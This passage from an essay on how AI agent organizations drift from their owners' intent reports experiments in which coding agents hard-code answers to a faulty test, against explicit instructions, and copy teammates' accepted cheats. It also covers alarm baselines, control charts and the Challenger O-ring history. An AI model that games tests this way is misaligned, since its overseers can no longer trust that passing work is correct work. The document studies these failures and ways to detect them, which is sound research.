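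Newer models have since replaced these too. The histories were artificial, so the results show how easily a misleading record can influence a model, but not how often a real business would build one up. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the exception, since it had the same histories available and did not follow them.

### What one accepted cheat did

The most detailed evidence on accepted conduct comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round in which it submitted work. About 80% of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

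Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong. For example, the task might be to add two numbers, and one test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent could submit correct code, which would fail that test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent could add a line that returned 5 whenever the inputs were 2 and 2. The written instructions prohibited this, stating "Do not special-case test inputs."

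When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 with a shared record of their teammates' work. An automatic check marked code as "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, including the faulty one. When the record included a teammate's cheat with that mark, 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

In the first round, when the record was empty and agents had no example to follow, 133 of 408 (33%) cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions telling teams that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the team instructions, again with an empty record, only 4 of 68 did.

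Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

For all three models, most of the increase came from the first example. The second and third added much less.

Commercial law would treat the same record differently. Express terms prevail over practice, and a single occasion does not establish a course of performance. These agents had an express term in their instructions, and most broke it after seeing one contrary example. The acceptance was also weak by legal standards. Under the Code, the party that accepts the conduct must know what it is accepting, but the automatic check only established that the code had passed the tests and could not distinguish a correct program from one that cheated.

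Agents followed their own apparent past conduct nearly as often as a teammate's. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it appeared to be a teammate's. Of the experiments, this one most closely resembles an organization following its own precedents, and it gives little reason to expect an agent to be more critical of its own record than of someone else's.

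Vaid cites research showing that people, too, break rules more readily after seeing others break them. The Code sets out what judges should infer from conduct and does not describe how merchants behave, so it is not evidence that merchants respect rules that agents ignore. A court can apply the order of priority after a dispute has begun, but an organization of AI agents may make thousands of decisions before anyone reviews them, so it needs a way to apply that order before its agents act.

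### Permission or instruction

An accepted cheat could lead other agents to think the conduct is permitted, or it could simply show them how to pass a test that no correct program can pass. A clear statement that the conduct was wrong should stop agents that are looking for permission, but agents that are looking for a method may copy the cheat anyway, so that case calls for a different remedy.

Vaid found evidence for both. Agents often mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning, and changing the label on an identical cheat changed how many agents copied it. The label experiments are better evidence because agents' written reasoning is unreliable. But most agents copied a cheat even when the automatic label was "rejected", which is hard to explain if they were looking for permission.

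A credit decision could also spread in both ways. A record of a sale on 54-day terms shows an agent that nobody stopped the sale and that longer credit can win an order. Telling the agents that the owners disapprove addresses only the first point. While longer credit remains the easiest way to reach a sales target, the record will still show agents how to reach it.

### Reversals, rejections and warnings

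If a bad decision has entered the record, the organization can mark it as a mistake, but many agents may still copy it. In one experiment, Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the agent responsible. The share of agents copying the cheat fell from 96% to 68%.

Catching cheats before they were accepted was also only a partial remedy. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved just 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats alongside the reviewer's decisions, and 59 of 172 cheated anyway. The rejected code was still there to copy, and Vaid suggests testing whether removing it from the shared record would stop the spread. For the wholesaler, that could mean keeping unauthorized sales in an archive for auditors while excluding them from the agents' searches.

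With gpt-4.1, a header saying that the whole record only described what teammates had done reduced copying slightly, from 86% to 80%. Admitting that the test was faulty reduced it to 44%. The same admission reduced copying from 61% to 32% with gpt-5.6-terra, but only from 95% to 81% with gpt-5.6-luna. Explaining specifically what was wrong seems to help more than a general disclaimer, though the benefit depends on the model.

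Warnings from other agents could be very effective, depending on their timing and placement. When a cheat had no label, a warning in the team's chat reduced the number of agents cheating from 54 of 84 to 18. In another experiment, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat after a warning, but 82% copied the same cheat after a warning if the record showed it as accepted. A note in the record itself had almost no effect, with 78 of 84 agents copying the cheat, compared with 81 without the note.

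Repeating the warning helped. In teams where one of six teammates had cheated and the cheat had no label, 61 of 80 agents copied it when they got no warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. The wholesaler's owners would do best to object when the agents first extend the payment period, and to put the objection where the agents will see it before the next sale.

Vaid also tested larger groups. In each of 12 networks of 256 agents, one agent cheated in every round, and each agent could see the latest work of six neighbors. No submission had an "accepted" label. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. Groups of language models can settle on arbitrary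 names without central direction, but their instructions prohibited the practice that spread here.

### Where agents did not follow the example

With an accepted example of the cheat in the record, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. It evidently identified the problem and gave the response that the instructions allowed, so an agent with a memory does not inevitably follow accepted examples.

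That result may not hold for all models from the same company. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and mentions a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5. Before relying on a model's resistance to bad precedents, an organization would need to test that model in conditions like its own.

The form of the example also mattered, so the 94% figure does not apply to every bad example. In an early experiment, showing lone agents an unattributed snippet of cheating code raised the number who cheated only from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the snippet to an accepted teammate made no difference. Agents were also much more likely to copy cheats written by other agents (48 of 84) than cheats written by the experimenters (11 of 84).

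Cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap narrowed to 39% versus 32%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

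These results are encouraging for organizations that regularly start new agents with short notes from the old ones. They are harder to reconcile with the refund experiment, in which a bad lesson persisted through the service agent's memory. The results may differ because the service agent kept seeing its past actions and their ratings, while Vaid's fresh agents received notes about a different problem and saw no accepted cheat.

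Each of Vaid's tasks was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments the first cheat was planted. Vaid did not test whether an accepted cheat would have lasting effects if it entered a shared memory. The wholesaler's agents would be closer to that case, because each new agent would inherit the earlier sales, including the terms that previous agents gave and the orders that followed.

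## Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose the owners had installed an alarm at the end of the wholesaler's first year that sounded whenever the payment period was more than 10% above a baseline. With a fixed baseline, the alarm compares each month's period with 30 days until the owners choose another figure. With a moving baseline, software recalculates the figure every month from recent sales. The choice of baseline determines whether the alarm ever alerts the owners to the longer terms.

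### The same drift against two baselines

After *n* months of lengthening, customers have 30 × 1.01ⁿ days to pay. An alarm with a fixed baseline first sounds when the period passes 33 days, in month 10 (33.1 days), and then sounds every month.

Now let the baseline be the average of the previous 12 months. If customers have *T* days this month, they had *T*/1.01 days last month, *T*/1.01² the month before, and so on. From month 12 onward, this month's period divided by the baseline is therefore

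12 ÷ (1/1.01 + 1/1.01² + … + 1/1.01¹²) = (12 × 0.01) ÷ (1 − 1.01⁻¹²) ≈ 1.066.

*T* cancels out, so the period is about 6.6% above the baseline whether customers have 34 days or 54. The gap is smaller before month 12, because the average still includes more months at 30 days, so the alarm never sounds.

| Month of lengthening | Days to pay | Above a fixed 30 days | Average of previous 12 months | Above that average |
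|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31.8 | 6.2% | 30.4 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 33.1 | 10.5% (alarm) | 31.2 | 6.4% |
| 12 | 33.8 | 12.7% (alarm) | 31.7 | 6.6% |
| 24 | 38.1 | 27.0% (alarm) | 35.7 | 6.6% |
| 60 | 54.5 | 81.7% (alarm) | 51.1 | 6.6% |

For steady monthly growth *g* and an average over *W* months, the ratio is

(*W* × *g*) ÷ (1 − (1 + *g*)⁻ᵂ).

An alarm based on a moving average doesn't go off if the drift is slow enough. With a 12-month average, it misses steady growth below about 1.5% a month, or nearly 20% a year. A 24-month average would catch the wholesaler's drift in month 13, but it would miss growth of 0.7% a month, which turns 30 days into almost 46 in five years.

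The moving baseline is still good at catching sudden changes. If the agents jumped to 60 days in month 61, the period would be 16% above the recent average, which would set off the alarm. The fixed alarm would have been sounding for over four years by then, so the owners couldn't use it to detect the jump. Owners who want to catch both gradual and sudden changes need both baselines.

### Limits from a period somebody has checked

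Factories have long had a method for choosing a baseline, the control chart, which Walter Shewhart set out in a 1931 book. It plots measurements over time against an upper and a lower limit, usually three standard errors either side of the average. A point outside the limits suggests that the process has changed. If the process is stable and its measurements are uncorrelated and normally distributed, only about three points in 1,000 fall outside by chance.

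The limits come from a reference period that an analyst has already checked for stability. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2023), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, describe this check as a repeated process of plotting the old data, investigating unusual values, removing those with a known and preventable cause, and fitting a model to the rest. The analyst starts monitoring new data only after this. In the control chart package for the statistical language R described in the guide *Phase I and Phase II*, the monitoring function applies the limits from the reference period and does not re-estimate them from new data.

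If the reference period already contains the fault, the fault becomes part of the baseline. Suppose an auditor arrives at the end of the wholesaler's third year and calculates limits from the previous 24 months, when payment terms grew from 30.3 days to 38.1. The average is 34.1 days and the standard deviation is 2.4 days, so the upper limit is 41.2 days. Payment terms will not cross that limit until month 32, because the drift raised the average and widened the limits around it.

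A check for stability would have revealed the problem. The usual chart for single monthly figures estimates the spread from the changes between one month and the next. These changes average about a third of a day, and dividing by 1.128, the standard conversion factor, gives a standard deviation of 0.3 days and limits of 33.2 and 35.0 days. Nineteen of the 24 months fall outside those limits, so the auditor would have known that this period could not serve as a reference.

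Slow drift also calls for a chart that accumulates small departures. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend using one to supplement Shewhart's chart, which is best at finding large shifts. One version is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart. The owners might ignore the first half-day of excess over 30 days each month, add any remainder to a running total, and sound an alarm when the total exceeds three days. The total reaches 3.6 days in month 6, when customers have only 31.8 days to pay. This method still needs a target that does not move with the agents' conduct.

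Passing the stability test also doesn't show that the agents did what the owners wanted. If the agents had given every customer 45 days from the start, the record would pass easily, although the owners might have wanted 30. In industry, the target for a process often comes from a customer's or regulator's specification. The wholesaler's first year is a stable reference period, but only the owners can say whether they wanted 30 days.

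### The case for letting a baseline move

A fixed baseline can preserve a poor first guess. The agents chose 30 days without asking anyone, and fixing the baseline there would make that choice the standard. The American steel industry's agreements did something similar when they protected a five-person crew on a machine that had only ever needed four.

Conditions also change. If competitors moved to 45 days, a wholesaler that kept to 30 might lose its best customers. If it followed them, a fixed alarm would go off every month over terms its owners were happy with, and they would soon ignore it.

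Quality engineers accept that limits need updating. *An overview of Phase I analysis for process improvement and monitoring* (2014) allows for periodic revision as a process improves, and Zwetsloot and colleagues recommend regular checks on whether the original model still fits. They describe a company that monitors escalator vibration and may need to update its system when it installs new escalators, changes its maintenance policy or faces new safety standards. But escalators also wear out, and a system that automatically adjusted to their growing vibration could hide a fault it should detect.

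For the same reason, analysts need to select the data for an update carefully. Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest using recent data that set off no alarm, after checking them much as an analyst would check the first reference period. The check is essential when the drift is slow. Under the wholesaler's 12-month average, no month sets off an alarm, so every month would qualify. Self-starting charts skip the check and update themselves after every sample that raises no alarm. Zwetsloot and colleagues warn that these charts rely on assumptions that can be impossible to verify, and cite advice to add a retrospective analysis once enough data exist.

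The best argument for moving baselines is therefore an argument for revising the standard, and owners can do that themselves without letting it change automatically. If they learn that competitors now give 45 days and choose to match them, they can set a new fixed baseline of 45 days. The harder problem is that people can review and approve every change and still end up with a result they would never have chosen.

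### The *Challenger* O-rings

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and all seven people aboard died. A joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters had failed. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, built the boosters in segments and sealed each "field joint" between them with two rubber O-rings. The secondary ring was supposed to hold back the burning gas if the primary failed. NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was in charge of the boosters.

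According to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the rings. When tests and flights showed that it did, both increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable. The table lists the main steps. The nozzle joint, where the exhaust nozzle meets the booster, also had two rings.

| Date | What engineers found | What officials did |
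|---|---|---|
| November 1981, second shuttle flight | Gas had eroded a primary ring in a field joint by 0.053 inches | The top-level review for the next flight did not discuss it |
| 1982 | Tests showed that the secondary ring might not seal once pressure opened the joint | Marshall reclassified the joint as lacking a dependable backup, and NASA waived its backup requirement in March 1983 |
| February 1984, flight 41-B | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint | NASA approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
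| January 1985, flight 51-C | At 53°F, the coldest launch so far, gas passed primary rings in two field joints and heat reached a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| April 1985, flight 51-B | A primary ring in a nozzle joint never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; the secondary ring also eroded | Marshall imposed a launch constraint in July, then waived it for the six flights before *Challenger*'s last |

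Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, both imposed and waived the constraint. He testified that it required reviewers to ask whether the latest damage was "within our experience base" and whether earlier tests still justified flying. The first question uses a moving baseline, because each shuttle that came back with a new kind of damage added that damage to the experience base.

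The history also resembles a contaminated reference period. The 0.053 inches of erosion on the second flight was the deepest found in a field joint on any recovered booster, so reviewers who looked only at depth could call all later field joint erosion familiar. But damage became more frequent, gas began to get past the primary ring, and by 1985 it had reached the secondary one.

Officials relied on calculation and testing as well as experience. In 1984 Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had sealed in a laboratory test. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, rejected this kind of reasoning. *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto* (Allinson, 1998) quotes him comparing it to finding a crack a third of the way through a bridge's beam and concluding that the bridge has a safety factor of three. The designers meant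 the beam not to crack, so any crack shows that the design has failed. Feynman's baseline was fixed at no erosion, and by that standard officials should have raised the alarm after the second flight.

The experience base was also incomplete. The night before *Challenger*'s last launch, managers looked at temperatures only for flights with damaged rings and saw no pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights and found that three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above had shown damage, compared with all four at 63°F or below. The joint temperature for that launch was 31°F, far outside the agency's experience, but NASA's reviews had largely left temperature out.

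### How reviewers came to accept the damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's managers made a disastrous mistake but did not commit misconduct. She called the process behind the mistake the "normalization of deviance," in which people come to treat a departure from what they expected as normal after seeing it repeatedly.

Vaughan explains in *System Effects*, a later chapter, why the warnings were less obvious at the time than they look now. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage might be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that engineers had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the warnings became routine, and damage that appears on nearly every flight is easy to mistake for normal operation. After Marshall raised the pressure of its nozzle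 joint leak test in 1983, the share of flights with nozzle ring trouble rose from 12% to 56%, and it reached 88% after another increase in 1985. The Commission concluded that the test was blowing holes in the protective putty.

In Vaughan's account, a first decision that meets with "no obvious failure" sets a precedent, and later decisions build on it. People who have defended the decision in front of colleagues find it harder to reverse, and newcomers learn that this is how the organization does things. NASA's formal reviews before each launch were open and adversarial, but senior reviewers depended on the project engineers for their information, so the reviews ratified the engineers' conclusions. Under schedule pressure, NASA stopped flights for clearly dangerous faults, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to study an ambiguous one at length.

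The conduct of the wholesaler's agents failed the legal tests because the owners did not know about the longer terms. The officials' acceptance of O-ring erosion comes close to passing them. The officials knew about the erosion, had repeated occasions to consider it, could have objected, and approved the flights. A court might well find a course of performance on such facts. But their acceptance could establish only what they had agreed to tolerate, and it had no effect on whether a cold rubber ring would seal.

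This limits the comparison with payment terms. If the wholesaler's owners understand 54-day terms and prefer them, nothing like a law of physics makes them wrong. But some of the terms' effects don't depend on the owners' approval either. A customer that cannot pay after 54 days will default whether or not the owners accepted the risk.

### Objections to Vaughan's account

Allinson mainly objects that Vaughan leaves no room for responsibility. He quotes her view that the participants' shared culture made a different launch decision unlikely, and replies that people in decision-making roles "bear the burden of choice". On the eve of the launch, Thiokol's engineers unanimously opposed it and four managers overruled them. Allinson thinks neither "routine" nor "mistake" describes that decision. He also objects that nobody told the astronauts about the O-rings, and that managers required the engineers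 to prove the launch unsafe when the burden of proof should have been on those who wanted to fly.

His criticism is strongest for that last night, when people who had a clear warning could have waited for warmer weather. It is weaker for the preceding four years, the period that matters for baselines. A gradual process can make a bad choice more likely without excusing the people who make it. Vaughan also answers part of the charge in her later chapter, where she says that the accident was preventable because it built up over a long time.

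Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds the book mostly persuasive but notes that Vaughan often infers good faith from the fact that managers followed the rules. This "tends to assume what needs to be proven", since people can follow rules as cover. Meiksins adds that Vaughan had limited access to events at Thiokol, where concern may have been greater than it appeared. Documents in the Commission's report support him, showing that some people at the company had not come to regard the damage as normal. In July 1985 the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his vice president of "a catastrophe of the highest order". In October another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, began a report with the word "HELP!"

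Accounts also differ on what senior officials knew. Vaughan writes that everyone at NASA knew about the problem and its history. The Commission found that word of the launch constraint, its waivers, and Thiokol's concern about cold never reached the top levels. In February 1985, an 18-page analysis that discussed temperature was cut to a single page that did not. NASA's chief engineer said he would have demanded a redesign if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a reliable backup. Officials have reason to say such things after an accident, but the documents support them about the cold, while supporting Vaughan about the erosion. A headquarters briefing in August 1985 listed every earlier case of erosion and concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The Commission thought this briefing was detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight, but NASA flew five more times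 through early January.

### Approval and reasons

An organization can still learn from its earlier decisions if it controls which of them count toward the baseline. NASA had versions of most of the obvious rules for this, so its experience is a useful test of them.

The most direct rule is to admit a precedent only after the principals have approved it with knowledge of the facts that a valid ratification would require. Suppose the wholesaler's agents must ask for approval whenever the payment period moves 10% from the last figure the owners approved. They would ask every ten months, or six times in five years, which would be little work for one practice. If 500 of the wholesaler's practices drifted at the same rate, the owners would receive 600 requests a year, which would take 100 hours at ten minutes each.

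The rule's weakness is that owners may approve all six requests. The last, from 49.3 days to 54.5, would look much like the five they had already approved. Each approval resets the baseline, so the owners can reach 54.5 days while knowing about every step. The August 1985 briefing shows that even seeing the complete history may not change the answer. It would help if each request also showed the change from the last standard the owners chose for themselves, so that the sixth read "54.5 days, up from 30". Owners could also ask someone who had not approved the earlier steps to review the total. After losing a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, NASA set up an engineering center to re-examine old decisions about recurring faults, going back to the start of the program. Vaughan questioned whether the center would have enough influence to overturn them.

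Another rule would admit a precedent only if it came with a stated reason. This would help keep an exception, such as extra credit after a flood, from being followed after the circumstances that justified it have passed. An AI agent could comply with almost no effort, but it can also produce a plausible reason for nearly any decision, and that reason may have played no part in making it.

NASA had specific reasons for flying, but they did not protect it. The reviews cited the backup ring as part of the case for flying long after NASA had officially stopped counting on it. But a specific reason can be proved wrong. In 1985 a nozzle ring lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the calculated maximum of 0.090. Mulloy explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and this one had not. Marshall blamed an inadequate leak test on that joint, raised the test pressure, and kept flying.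 Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to Mulloy that the result should also have cast doubt on the analysis for the field joints.

A reason is therefore most useful as a prediction, with a consequence if the prediction fails. The agents might write that 34-day terms will raise orders by 5% without increasing late payments. If orders do not rise, or late payments increase, the precedent drops out of the baseline until the owners review it. Somebody has to measure the results, though, and some good decisions will fail the test through bad luck.

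### Expiry dates

A precedent could also expire after a set time unless the owners renew it. The owners would have to review each precedent again, which limits the damage from a bad approval. But this adds work and makes it harder for customers to plan, since a shop with 45-day terms would not know whether it would still have them next year.

The permission should expire, and the standard should then return to the owners' figure of 30 days rather than to the agents' most recent practice. Expiry alone is not enough, because the moving average already drops each month's figure after a year but replaces it with a higher one, which helps the baseline drift.

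Somebody had to waive NASA's launch constraint for each flight, so the permission to fly expired every time. Mulloy granted the waiver six times in a row, and a renewal that the same person always grants becomes a formality. The system for tracking problems put a time limit on scrutiny instead. In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote the request to close the O-ring problem while his team was still looking for a solution, and told the Commission that he did it "because I was asked to". Five days before the accident, the system listed the problem as closed. Mulloy called this an error, but because of it nobody raised the constraint at the last review, and the permission to fly stayed in place.

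A renewal is a better safeguard if a different person decides it, or if the case for renewing has to get stronger each time. An organization can also cap the number of renewals and then require either a permanent change to the mandate or a return to the old terms.

### Records and silence

Keeping the record separate from any rule drawn from it also makes a mistaken rule easier to correct. The wholesaler would store every sale, but "customers get 54 days" would become a rule only if it met the organization's other conditions. An auditor who later doubted the rule could go back to the sales and draw a new conclusion. The shuttle's flight history, for example, seemed to show no pattern until somebody included the undamaged flights, which made the link between cold and damage clear.

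Separating approved from unapproved sales takes some storage and a good deal of discipline, since somebody has to label which sales had approval. Agents may also miss real improvements in the raw records that nobody has reviewed. The main weakness is that agents with access to those records may follow them anyway, as most did in Vaid's experiment even after an audit had reversed an accepted cheat. They may also derive a deleted rule from the records again, as Wang and colleagues warned. Unapproved sales therefore belong in an archive that only auditors can search.

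Finally, the owners could state in the mandate that their silence does not count as approval. Like a no-waiver clause, this takes only one sentence. It would stop the agents from citing an unanswered report as consent, and it would protect owners who are busy or cannot judge the terms. But it would also delay decisions. If a good customer needs 45 days and the owners are away for two weeks, the agents have to refuse or wait, and the customer may go elsewhere.

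Such a reservation would have done little at NASA, where officials accepted the damage in writing. It also governs only what the agents may infer, so the terms can still lengthen. Owners who read about longer terms every month and never act on the reservation will weaken it, much as a firm can lose the benefit of a no-waiver clause by ignoring it. They can make it more effective by adding an instruction that, if they do not reply, new sales stay at 30 days or at the last period they expressly approved.
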